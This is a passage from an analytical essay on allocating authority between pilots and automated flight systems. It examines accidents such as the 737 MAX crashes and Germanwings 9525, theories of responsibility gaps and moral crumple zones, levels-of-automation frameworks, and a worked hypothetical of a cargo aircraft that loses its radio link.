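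Both crews were right to want the nose up. They needed an override that worked before they had identified the fault. A rule that the pilot always prevails would have changed little, since Boeing already claimed to follow one. Boeing's revised MCAS software compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack rises. It also cannot move the tail farther than a pilot can counter by pulling back, so a pilot no longer has to know what MCAS is to overpower it.

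### Germanwings 9525: a deliberate crash

On 24 March 2015, the captain of an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit at 38,000 feet. Within about a minute, the copilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. He kept the door locked and did not answer air traffic control. The captain, who was legally in command, tried to break the door down. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. An automatic ground warning had sounded for roughly the last 25 seconds. French investigators concluded that the copilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately.

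The autopilot did what the copilot had set it to do, and the ground warning could not intervene. An automatic recovery system like the F-16's might have pulled the aircraft up, but the copilot could have cancelled the recovery, as an F-16 pilot can. To stop him, the system would have had to lock out every command from the cockpit. If the terrain or position data were false on another flight, that lockout could prevent an innocent crew from saving the aircraft. Even a recovery the copilot could not cancel might not have been enough, because he could also have shut down the engines.

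The descent lasted long enough for someone on the ground to have taken control by radio, if the aircraft had allowed it. But a radio link that could override the cockpit would also give attackers a way to seize an airliner. Protection against hijackers can also backfire. The captain could not get into the cockpit because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001.

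Soon after the crash, the European regulator recommended that airlines always keep two people in the cockpit, though it later relaxed that advice. A flight attendant in the cockpit might have opened the door for the captain without knowing how to fly or having any authority over the controls. It is impossible to know whether she could have done so against a determined copilot.

### Autoland: conscious pilots who did not take over

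The pilots did not contest control when Garmin's system landed their Beechcraft King Air in Colorado on 20 December 2025. The plane had left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it lost cabin pressure.

Early reports suggested that the pilots were incapacitated. The system had broadcast "pilot incapacitation" by radio, and the FAA's first statement, quoted in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, mentioned only that the pilot had lost communication with controllers. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, then said that the pilots were conscious and had deliberately left the system in control, according to Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. The company also told King Air Magazine, in *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, that the pilots did not know why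 the cabin had lost pressure and were ready to fly by hand if the system malfunctioned.

This account comes from the operator, not an official investigator. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current, an aviation news service, examined the case. The FAA opened an investigation.

The broadcast was incorrect because of how the system determines whether anyone can fly. FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that, after an emergency descent, the system checks whether the pilot responds and takes over if she doesn't. Inagaki and Sheridan's model also treats inaction as a sign that the pilot can't fly. That inference is usually sensible, but a conscious pilot may leave the controls alone because she is busy or wants the computer to continue.

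The safe landing does not show that the computer was a better choice than the pilots. According to The Air Current, Garmin and the FAA had assumed that nobody on board could fly, so the system had to meet less demanding reliability standards than automatic landing systems on airliners. Even a fairly unreliable system is far better than nothing if the only pilot is unconscious, but with two conscious pilots, the system should be compared with a landing by hand.

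That comparison is not straightforward. Garmin's system does not monitor other traffic or change its route when controllers ask, and it cannot abandon a landing and try again. But the pilots faced ice and mountains with an unexplained fault, and flying by hand would have added to their work. A reader commenting on Ryan's report argued that the pilots could have descended sooner by turning west towards lower ground, but nobody has shown whether that would have been safer.

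The King Air's approved flight manual limits the system to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The operator defended the crew's decision by citing the pilot's legal power to depart from rules in an emergency. A rule requiring conscious pilots to take over would have removed an option the crew considered safer. The crew kept final authority throughout because they could cancel the system at any time. However, another pilot in the area recorded a crew member saying they could talk only on the emergency frequency. This restriction made it harder for them to explain what was happening.

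By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, but this was still its only recorded use in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success in one attempt is very weak statistical evidence of reliability. At 95% confidence, it rules out only failure rates above 95%.

### No single rule fits all six

The last column of this table is a judgement about what might have helped, not a finding by investigators.

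| Case | Who controlled the flight path | Who was right | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | Each crew, following different instructions | The controller or TCAS, if both crews had followed the same one | A rule that both crews follow TCAS |
| Qantas 72 | The computers, for about two seconds | The captain | A quick way to exclude the faulty unit |
| Air France 447 | The copilots | The stall warning | Automation that kept the aircraft steady before handing over |
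| 737 MAX | The pilots and the software in turn | The pilots | Software that a pilot could overpower without a diagnosis |
| Germanwings 9525 | The copilot, through the autopilot | The captain and the ground warning | A second person in the cockpit |
| Autoland | The computer, with the pilots' consent | No disagreement | Better communication with the pilots |

A rule that the pilot's command always prevails would have let the Qantas captain resist the dive. But the Air France copilots already had that authority, and the Germanwings copilot used it to kill everyone on board. TCAS would probably have separated the aircraft over Überlingen if the computer's command had always prevailed, but the crew who saved the Lion Air aircraft the day before its crash could not have done so.

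Better information would have helped in most of these cases. The Tupolev's crew did not know that the Boeing was also descending, and the Lion Air captain was fighting software that his manual did not describe. The Air France copilots had a correct warning but did not understand their situation. Germanwings is the exception, because the copilot knew exactly what the aircraft was doing, and clearer displays or better training would not have changed his intentions.

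The Qantas and 737 MAX cases also show that an override has to suit the time available. The Qantas captain would have needed to act before the dive. The Lion Air captain had several minutes, but no simple action that would permanently stop the software. Pilots can use the F-16's cancel switch without diagnosing the fault, so it is a better model for protection that might act on false data, although it would not stop a pilot who wants to crash.

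### The flights that nobody investigated

These cases cannot show how often pilots or machines are right when they disagree, because investigators usually study flights that went badly. The Lion Air crew who switched off the trim were right to overrule the computer, but their flight became widely known only because the same aircraft crashed the next day. The faulty Qantas unit had also sent out false data in September 2006, on the same aircraft, without causing a dive. The ATSB counted only three such faults in more than 128 million hours of operation by units of that model.

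Successful interventions by computers are just as easy to miss. When hard protection stops a pilot from stalling an airliner, the flight usually continues and the passengers never hear about it. Accident collections therefore include the Qantas dive but omit most of the stalls that the same kind of software may have prevented. The ATSB knew of no other case, in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and similar A340s, in which this design flaw had changed an aircraft's path.

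It is also uncertain what would have happened under another rule. An automatic pull-up might have saved the Germanwings flight, or the copilot might have found another way to crash the plane. A rule chosen because it would have prevented one accident would also apply to millions of other flights and might cause crashes on some of them.

Many airlines already analyse recorded flight data, so they could collect better evidence from ordinary flights. They could count how often a pilot overrode a computer or a computer limited a pilot's command, and have reviewers judge which was right each time. That would begin to provide figures for *f*, *r* and *h*, the rates needed to compare pilots with computers.

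## Who answers for the machine's decisions, and who may break a rule

Better records of ordinary flights could show how often pilots and computers are right when they disagree, but not who should answer when a computer is wrong. Aviation law usually names the pilot in command. That is hard to defend when the pilot could not have stopped the computer, because three claims that each seem reasonable then conflict:

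1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome, so that others can fairly blame her for it, only if she could control it.
2. The pilot in command is responsible for the whole flight.
3. A machine controls part of the flight, and the pilot cannot change what it does.

During the Qantas dive, the captain was legally responsible for an aircraft that did not respond to his stick, yet hardly anyone would blame him for the injuries. A lawyer could reconcile these by distinguishing legal duty from blame. The law gives the pilot a duty to complete the flight safely and to explain what went wrong, and a person can have that duty without deserving blame. This distinction does not settle who, if anyone, deserves blame for the injuries.

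A hypothetical accident makes the possible answers easier to compare. A delivery drone loses a motor over a town, and its software has to find somewhere to land. A neural network trained on aerial photographs misidentifies the grey awning of a market stall as empty pavement and selects it as the landing site. The drone falls through the awning and breaks a stallholder's shoulder. A flight coordinator watching 20 drones had four seconds to reject the site but did not.

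### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) accepts that responsibility requires control and concludes that nobody is responsible for some of what machines do. He starts with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer passes control to the operator by explaining in a manual how the machine will behave. The operator then answers for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer answers if it does not. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded.

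Machines that learn do not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses the records to choose its route. It then falls into a hole. The technician on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. A machine that learns by trial and error also must make errors, so its programmer cannot promise to remove them all.

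Everyone involved with the drone could make a similar defence. The coordinator did not choose the awning, the delivery company followed the manual, and the manufacturer trained the network competently. The stallholder would then have suffered an accident that was nobody's fault. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

Matthias's argument is weaker for the networks that regulators are likely to approve first, which stop learning before they enter service. The manufacturer can test the same network that will fly, and could find out how often it mistakes fabric for pavement. Matthias does not think statistics help, because even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, any one of them could still make an error. But an engine maker does not escape responsibility merely because it cannot predict which engine will fail. Matthias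 also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings. In The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, instead gives up the claim that responsibility always requires control. She argues that people who decide to delegate a task to a machine remain responsible for what it does, even if they could not foresee the harm. These people include whoever delegates on the spot and those who earlier designed, constrained and approved the machine for that purpose. The stallholder's injury would be attributable to the company's staff, the engineers and probably the officials who approved the drone, so it would be fair to examine their conduct.

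Porter treats whether they deserve blame as a separate question. They do if they were negligent or if the purpose of the flight did not justify the risk. Delivering blood to a hospital might justify a risk that delivering cookies would not. On her account, somebody is responsible in almost every case, though the stallholder may struggle to get an explanation from so many people.

### Blaming the nearest person

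A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure in a similar way. This protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", she writes in a passage quoted by The Observer. The newspaper's examples include the Air France 447 pilots and the safety driver in the Uber car.

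The flight coordinator risks becoming a moral crumple zone. The delivery company could truthfully say that a trained person was monitoring the drone and could reject the landing site. Most people would not guess that she had four seconds to decide and 19 other aircraft to watch. The FAA's proposed rule could put real coordinators in a similar position, because it would give them a duty to intervene but probably no manual control.

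Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone helps explain how the wrong person gets blamed, but to decide whether that has happened, we have to judge how much control the person had. Air France 447 is a difficult case because the pilots made serious mistakes. They would still be a crumple zone if blaming them drew attention away from their poor training and the flawed stall warning.

### Control from a distance

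In debates about autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners have called for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it means. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a definition that does not require anyone at the controls. It compares a machine's designers and users to a drunk driver. She may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive.

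They set two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires the machine to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts changed. They illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. The drone's network may have made the same kind of mistake. People wanted it to avoid anyone on the ground, but it had learned to look for flat grey surfaces.

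The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the machine must understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may fairly blame her for those effects. Suppose the drone's engineers knew that the network had trouble with awnings but assumed that the delivery company would deal with the risk. The company's operations supervisor accepted responsibility for every landing but believed that the network could recognise a market stall. No one person both understood the network's limits and accepted responsibility for its effects, so there was a responsibility gap. The company could have closed it before the flight by training the supervisor properly.

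Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracing to pilots as well. A pilot should check before a flight that her equipment will let her do what she ought to do, or have someone check for her. If she neglects this and then cannot avoid a collision, she may be responsible because of her earlier neglect. But designers must not make the check unreasonably difficult. Boeing left MCAS out of the 737 MAX pilots' manuals, so on this account much of the responsibility for the Lion Air crash traces back to the company.

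The definition does not settle whose reasons a machine should track. The delivery company wants to save its drone, while the stallholder wants it to crash somewhere else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about this, and that a machine under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends. In practice, it is also hard to tell whether people have such control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' own reports with measurements of their behaviour to assess this in partly automated cars.

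### A company that has to answer

The stallholder may care less about who deserves blame than about who must explain the accident and put things right. Blanks and colleagues think that only a person or an organisation of people can be accountable, and that the accountable party will probably be the operator. Here that is the delivery company, which chose, configured and maintained the software and wrote the procedures for using it. Making the company accountable would give the stallholder a single party to approach, much as an airline remains accountable for an engine it sent to an outside shop.

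An operator can properly answer for the software's decisions only if it knows how the software makes them and how each setting affects them. Blanks and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to define the limits of their automation and let operators configure it to follow the operators' own procedures. If the manufacturer had concealed the problem with awnings, the delivery company could still owe the stallholder an explanation, but it would have a strong complaint against the manufacturer.

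In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that someone who sets an AI system to work must answer for the harm it does, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. She can have this duty, which they call strict moral answerability, without deserving blame. A company's duty to answer for a choice that none of its staff made is similar, so it may be less unfair than it seems.

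Making accountability depend on what someone could have done beforehand removes much of the original conflict. It is also a reason not to hold the pilot responsible for everything. Before the Qantas flight, Airbus could have found the flaw in its software, but the captain had no realistic way to do so.

### Measuring a person's share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, tried to quantify how much a person contributes to what an automated system does. They call this contribution causal responsibility and measure it using entropy, the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0.

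Let Z be the action that the system takes, and Y everything that the automation has sensed, concluded and selected. The person's share is then:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z), where H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows the automation's output, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The share is 0 if the output completely determines the action and 1 if it gives no information about the action.

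Suppose the drone's software recommends "land here" half the time and "keep looking" the other half, and the coordinator follows each recommendation 90 times in 100. The two actions are equally common, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Given the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so her share is 0.47. If she followed the software 99 times in 100, her share would be 0.08.

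Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon system in which a person and a computer both try to tell targets from other objects. The person always has the final say, but her share fell below 20% when the computer was more than twice as sensitive to the difference, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as sensitive. The results were the same whether she had to approve each attack or only had the power to stop it. They conclude that keeping a person in the loop can expose her to blame without giving her much influence.

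Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model assumes people are perfectly rational and know exactly how good the automation is. The measure is an average over many decisions, so it cannot give the coordinator's share of responsibility for one stallholder's injury. It leaves out the engineers because it counts their choices as part of the automation. It also does not distinguish good contributions from bad ones. A coordinator would score 1 if she ignored the software and tossed a coin, and 0 if she neglected her duty by approving every site without looking.

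The power to overrule a machine can also be valuable when the pilot's score is low. In the earlier invented example of selective overrides, a pilot overruled a machine 900 times in 10 million decisions and cut total mistakes from 1,000 to 300. If the two options came up equally often and she overruled each equally often, her share would be only about 0.001. Final authority can therefore prevent most of a system's mistakes while hardly affecting this measure, because the mistakes are rare.

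### Whether software can break a rule

An aircraft with nobody flying it may need to break a rule to prevent an accident. US law gives that power to the pilot in command and to airline dispatchers but, as Blanks and colleagues point out, not to the operator as an organisation.

The case for letting software break a rule is that obeying the rule can sometimes cause a collision. Suppose a drone that must stay below 400 feet meets a helicopter and can avoid it only by climbing above the limit. If its software can never break a rule, the drone will hit the helicopter. There is no time to ask a person for permission, and the radio link may have failed.

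The case against giving software the pilot's power to break a rule is that she has to do more than make the climb. She has to judge that following the rule would be dangerous and how far to depart from it, and she may have to explain her decision to the regulator. Software can record its actions but cannot take responsibility for them. Blanks and colleagues also ask whether the technology is mature enough to perceive such a situation and judge it properly.

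Much of this disagreement disappears if the regulator approves the climb beforehand. The drone is then following a rule that says to stay below 400 feet unless it has to climb to avoid another aircraft. NASA's multi-monitor software can make similar exceptions, because its weights can treat a likely collision as worse than entering a restricted zone. Software can apply such exceptions without having the power to break rules itself.

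The pilot's emergency power to break a rule matters most in situations where nobody has written an exception. To use that power, software would have to recognise when a rule no longer served its purpose. Baum and colleagues point out that AI systems can already choose actions in open-ended surroundings with little supervision. Such systems may therefore come to make these judgements well, but for now regulators' limits on machine learning would keep them out of this role on most passenger aircraft. Even if software became better than pilots at deciding when to break a rule, a person or company would still have to answer for the decision.

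### Approving contingency actions in advance

A person might instead exercise the emergency power before the flight. Blanks and colleagues suggest that an operator could write contingency actions that depart from the usual rules and have the regulator approve them as part of the company's procedures. They leave open whether configuring software in this way would count as exercising command authority.

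Baum and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds that instructing an AI in advance and reviewing its records afterwards can be a real form of oversight. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. The secretary would be useless to its owner if she had to approve every reply, but a periodic review of general patterns could miss what matters to her. They propose that she set rules, values and limits in advance, along with conditions under which the secretary must consult her, and later inspect its records and revise her instructions. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes a related approach for autonomous weapons, in which people would write "advance control directives" before deployment.

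A manager with a fleet of drones is in much the same position as the secretary's owner. If one of them injures somebody, her instructions and the drone's records can help to show what went wrong. Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, which could each have caused the accident at the market:

- **Specification:** the manager listed the square as a safe landing site and forgot about market days.
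- **Translation:** she asked for an empty site, but the engineers programmed the drone to look for one where nothing was moving.
- **Compliance:** the instructions were correct, but the software did not follow them.
- **Inspection:** another drone had nearly landed on an awning the week before, and nobody read its records.

These failures trace back to different people, but an investigator who looked only at the last four seconds might blame the coordinator for all of them.

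The main objection is that whoever approves an action in advance cannot know the details of the emergency, such as how many people will be in the square or whether the usual landing site will be on fire. A longer list of exceptions covers more situations, but only those that somebody imagined. Operators also have a financial reason to write exceptions that protect their aircraft, so a regulator would have to check whose safety each one served.

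### Whether authority has to be exercised at the time

Those who want a person to decide during the flight can cite US law, which lets a pilot break a rule only as far as the emergency requires. Nobody can judge months in advance exactly how far a drone will need to depart from the rules. A person following the flight may also notice that an approved action has become dangerous.

But a person can be present without exercising much judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on trust in how it will perform. They quote a US delegation at international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises little judgement, and that people can also exercise judgement through automation. *Reasons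 underdetermination in meaningful human control* warns that human supervision may be ineffective when a system works far faster than people can.

Airline crews already make some emergency decisions before take-off, such as using V1 to determine whether to stop after an engine failure. The captain keeps her authority when she decides this in advance, and she can still respond differently if something unexpected happens.

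The two kinds of authority can work together. According to Baum and colleagues, instructions written in advance should include the conditions for calling a person. A drone with a healthy battery could hover while it waited for that person's decision, but one that had lost a motor could not wait and would need an approved action to fall back on. If a drone could not wait and nobody had foreseen its situation, it would have to rely on general priorities, such as protecting people before property, and its operator would have to answer for the result.

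EASA's *Introduction of a regulatory framework for the operation of drones* (2023) assumes in its proposed rules that a human is always in command, giving the reason that "autonomous operations are excluded". This assumption seems to rule out giving the emergency power to software, but the document does not argue that a machine could never be fit to command. EASA has since drafted guidance on AI that operates with little or no human intervention, so it may have to revisit the assumption.

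EASA allows different people in the operator's organisation to hold command and control, and one remote pilot to control several drones at once. Control can pass from one remote pilot to another, but the rules do not cover a handover of command.

These rules are harder to apply when a drone loses its radio link. The person in command can no longer give it orders, and nobody else has taken over. If a human is still in command, it is only through instructions people gave the drone before the link failed. EASA's assumption therefore already depends on authority that people exercise in advance.

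## What a framework for allocating authority would need

For people to exercise authority before a flight, someone has to write down who decides what, and in which circumstances. Engineers and psychologists have proposed ways to divide work between people and machines since the early 1950s, and each proposal settles part of the question.

### Lists and levels

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that compared people with the machines of the day. Inagaki reproduces the comparison, a list of eleven entries. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly with smooth and precise force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly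 and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. The simplest way to use Fitts's list is to give each task to whichever does it better.

Some entries that favoured people now favour machines. Computers store far more than any person can remember, and neural networks recognise many patterns well. Fitts and his colleagues had warned that they could not foresee what engineers would build. A more lasting problem is that a general comparison does not show whether the person or the machine is better in a particular case. Sheridan pointed out that designers who use the list need data for the specific context, and those data mostly do not exist. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a similar complaint from 1985 about allocation methods in general. The better party can also change during a flight, because a pilot who outperforms the computer when rested may not do so after ten hours.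 Inagaki therefore wants designers to decide both who does each task and when.

Designers do not always make the comparison. Some automate everything they can and leave the rest to the pilot. What remains is close to the job of handling rare emergencies, which Acubed thinks people do badly. The review *function allocation myths process and emerging methods* starts with the questions of whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. Those are sensible questions, but a system could meet both conditions and still take a decision that people were entitled to make.

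The best-known alternative to Fitts's list came from work on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share the control of remote submersibles. Their scale has ten levels of automation, which run as follows in a simplified version:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
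3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person if it selects that option.
10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

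Inagaki puts airliners' collision warnings at level 4, because the equipment recommends a manoeuvre that the pilots must fly. He puts the F-16's ground collision system at level 6. In his view, a person keeps final authority up to level 5 and may lose it from level 6 up.

The main criticism of such scales is that they describe who acts but don't help anyone decide who should. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, object that the scales contain no rules for switching between levels. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated the response to a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear power station at levels 5, 6 and 7. The response was fastest at level 6, but level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. Someone still has to decide whether speed or workload matters more, because the scale gives no way to rank them.

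The scale also leaves out whether the person can undo what the computer has done, a power central to final authority. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer tells her after it acts. An F-16 pilot can cancel an automatic recovery that has already begun, but the Qantas captain could not cancel the dive. Critics cited in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also argue that level schemes treat the allocation as fixed and people and machines as interchangeable. Sheridan himself later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels.

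In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered part of this criticism by dividing work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can have its own level of automation. A committee of the US National Research Council, considering air traffic control, favoured high automation for acquiring and analysing information but wanted human controllers to make most decisions.

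This division is useful, but the functions affect one another. Inagaki describes an engine fire during take-off in which the computers delay the fire bell until, for example, the aircraft reaches 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since the decision speed, V1. The pilot still decides what to do, but the designers influence her decision by controlling when she hears the alarm. They presumably have a good reason, since a loud alarm could provoke a dangerous attempt to stop. But anyone who asked only who made the decision would miss their influence.

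### Time, workload and the radio link

NASA's scheme for keeping aircraft apart goes further by changing the allocation with the circumstances. In *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues use four similar functions and consider who should lead when two remotely piloted aircraft approach each other. Their answer depends on how soon the aircraft will come too close, how many aircraft each pilot controls, and whether the radio link works. The table shows who leads in assessing the conflict and planning a way out of it.

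| Situation | Conflict far ahead | Conflict closer | Conflict imminent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot for each aircraft | Air traffic controller | Remote pilot | Aircraft |
| A few pilots for many aircraft | Remote pilot | Software in the ground station | Aircraft |
| Lost link | Aircraft | Aircraft | Aircraft |

A controller can take the lead in resolving a conflict only while there is time to assess it, radio an instruction and wait for a response. A remote pilot with several aircraft may respond too slowly for this, so she takes over the early planning from the controller, with help from software, and the software takes the lead sooner than it otherwise would. If the link to the aircraft fails, nobody on the ground can command it, but controllers can still move other traffic out of its way.

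Each change of leader has a stated reason, which the ten levels lack. But Sakakeeny and colleagues note that the lead role means authority and "not always responsibility". They leave open whether a remote pilot should remain responsible for an aircraft that acts on its own authority, and how long the pilot could still intervene. Almost everybody involved in keeping aircraft apart wants the same result, but when an aircraft in trouble must endanger one group of people or another, the time left does not determine which group it should be.

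### Ten requirements

The requirements in the next table are the author's synthesis, not a published standard. The technical ones depend on facts that engineers can test, and the normative ones depend on what people owe one another.

| What a framework must specify | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The task and the conditions | Technical | A computer that avoids stalls well may choose landing sites badly |
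| Who may act, veto an action and take back control | Both | One party may be best at starting an action and another at noticing that it is a mistake |
| Evidence of who is right in disagreements | Technical | Average reliability also counts decisions on which both parties agree |
| The time available and the time a person needs | Technical | A veto is useless if the aircraft crashes before she can use it |
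| What each party must know | Both | People cannot correct a mistake they cannot see, or fairly take the blame for it |
| How control passes, and what happens if the transfer fails | Technical | Each party may believe that the other is flying |
| Which decisions stay with people however reliable machines become | Normative | Some choices turn on values, and a good safety record does not settle those |
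| Who sets the rules and values in advance | Normative | A company should not decide alone how much risk its flights impose on others |
| Who answers afterwards | Normative | Blame otherwise tends to fall on the nearest person |
| When people review the allocation | Both | Equipment, pilots' skills and the public's tolerance of risk all change |

A framework needs to define exactly the powers to act and to take back control. Tessier and Dehais distinguish three grades of authority over something that two parties can control, such as an aircraft's pitch. With *access*, a party can use the control when it is free. With *pre-emption*, it can take the control from the other party. With a *control guarantee*, it can also keep the other party from taking the control back. The Qantas stall protection had a control guarantee for about two seconds. On the Lion Air 737 MAX, the captain and the software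 could each pre-empt the other and did so repeatedly. Tessier and Dehais warn that two parties with equal powers of pre-emption can go on taking control from each other indefinitely. Specifying only that "the pilot can override the software" does not rule this out.

Designers can calculate how long an aircraft can safely wait for its pilot's command. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) considers a drone that meets another aircraft while its pilot's commands are delayed by a radio round trip that can take from 0.2 to 10 seconds. Software calculates the safe waiting time in advance for different relative positions, speeds and headings of the other aircraft. It allows for the different ways that aircraft might turn, climb or change speed, and weighs the danger of waiting another second against evading immediately. In 10,000 simulated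 encounters, the drone never had a near mid-air collision, and it used pilots' commands about 16% more than it did without the waiting rule. With 95% confidence, this result rules out only a near-collision rate above about 3 in 10,000, and it depends on how realistically the simulated aircraft behave. But unlike a fixed deadline, the method gives the pilot as much time as is safe in each encounter.

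The time a person needs is harder to estimate because it depends on what she was doing beforehand. An FAA design standard warns that people who are less actively involved may respond more slowly in an emergency. A disagreement with the automation can also slow a person's response. Tessier and Dehais describe flight simulator experiments in which people absorbed in such a conflict missed visual and audible alarms. Response times measured in a calm test may therefore underestimate how long a person needs.

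Workload matters for the same reason. One condition in *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* is that each person or machine must be able to handle all its tasks together, including coordinating with others. Sakakeeny and colleagues imagine one pilot with four aircraft. One has just taken off, one is cruising, one is taxiing and one is joining the traffic at an airport without a control tower. She could probably manage any one of them, but an emergency on one might leave her no attention for the rest.

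### When the requirements conflict

A person may be entitled to make a decision but have no time to make it. Measuring her reaction time more accurately will not resolve that conflict, but the operator can ask her to decide before the flight or choose a route that gives her more time. If neither is possible, the flight should not go ahead unless the regulator is willing to openly drop the requirement that she make the decision.

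A framework should probably use normative requirements first, to rule out unacceptable allocations of authority, and then use technical evidence to choose among the rest. Making better landing software would not entitle a manufacturer to decide how much danger a town should bear. But technical evidence can also show that someone given authority cannot exercise it, as when a pilot has final legal authority over an aircraft she cannot control.

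The order could lead to extra deaths because it keeps some decisions for people. Raz's independence condition offers little support for keeping a decision for people when most of the victims would be people other than those deciding. The list of reserved decisions should therefore be short, and people should make them in advance where they can. Someone who believes that a person must make certain choices at the time, as many do about killing in war, will accept a greater risk of extra deaths.

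Technical requirements can also conflict. A switch that lets a pilot cancel a false recovery also lets a disoriented pilot cancel a correct one. Engineers should compare the two errors using the earlier calculation for disagreements. Frequent review creates another difficulty, because each change to the software weakens the evidence gathered from the previous version. According to an online NASA lecture, more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. That is a reason to demand more evidence before increasing a machine's authority than before reducing it.

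### A cargo aircraft loses its link

In a hypothetical case, a single-engine cargo aircraft with nobody on board is flying at dusk when its oil pressure starts to fall. A minute later, it loses its radio link. The nearest runway is four minutes away but closed for resurfacing. The next one is open but 15 minutes away, beyond a town. In 90 seconds the aircraft will pass the last point from which it can safely turn back to the closed runway.

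The task is to choose a landing site with a failing engine and no communications link. A good record at separate tasks, such as avoiding other traffic or flying the approach, is weak evidence of competence at this one. The manufacturer has tested the software and experienced pilots on similar simulated emergencies, and reviewers have judged every case in which they chose differently. If the software was right in all of 300 such disagreements, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that it is wrong in fewer than about 1 in 100 of them. The reviewers can judge whether the software estimated the risks well, but they have no special standing to decide whose safety should count for more.

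While the link works, the remote pilot chooses the runway. Once the aircraft has received no signal for ten seconds, the software may choose, and nobody can veto its choice. The pilot needs about 40 seconds to understand the situation and decide, so she can normally use her authority only if the link returns within 50 seconds of failing.

The transfer of control back to the pilot could go wrong if the link failed in only one direction. The pilot might send a command, see no response and send a different one, while the aircraft received both. The software should reject old commands and return control to the pilot only after both she and the aircraft have confirmed that the link works both ways. Until then, her screen should show that she is not in control.

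The software knows the state of the engine but not whether anyone is still working on the closed runway. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that people are there and, if they are, a 1 in 5 chance that the landing kills someone. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 50 chance that the engine stops where the aircraft cannot glide clear of the town, and a 3 in 10 chance that such a crash kills someone there. The probabilities of a death are then:

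- **Closed runway:** 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- **Open runway:** 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006

On these figures, the aircraft should continue over the town. It should use the closed runway only if the chance that people are on it is below 3 in 100.

However, people on the ground can change those figures without changing the aircraft's course. If they know that the aircraft will always use the nearest runway in this situation, they can telephone the airport and have the runway cleared. If airport staff succeed nine times in ten, the risk at the closed runway falls to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.002, which is a third of the risk of flying on. A simple rule that everyone knows can therefore be safer than a careful calculation whose result nobody can predict. Sakakeeny and colleagues likewise ask how to make aircraft predictable after a lost link.

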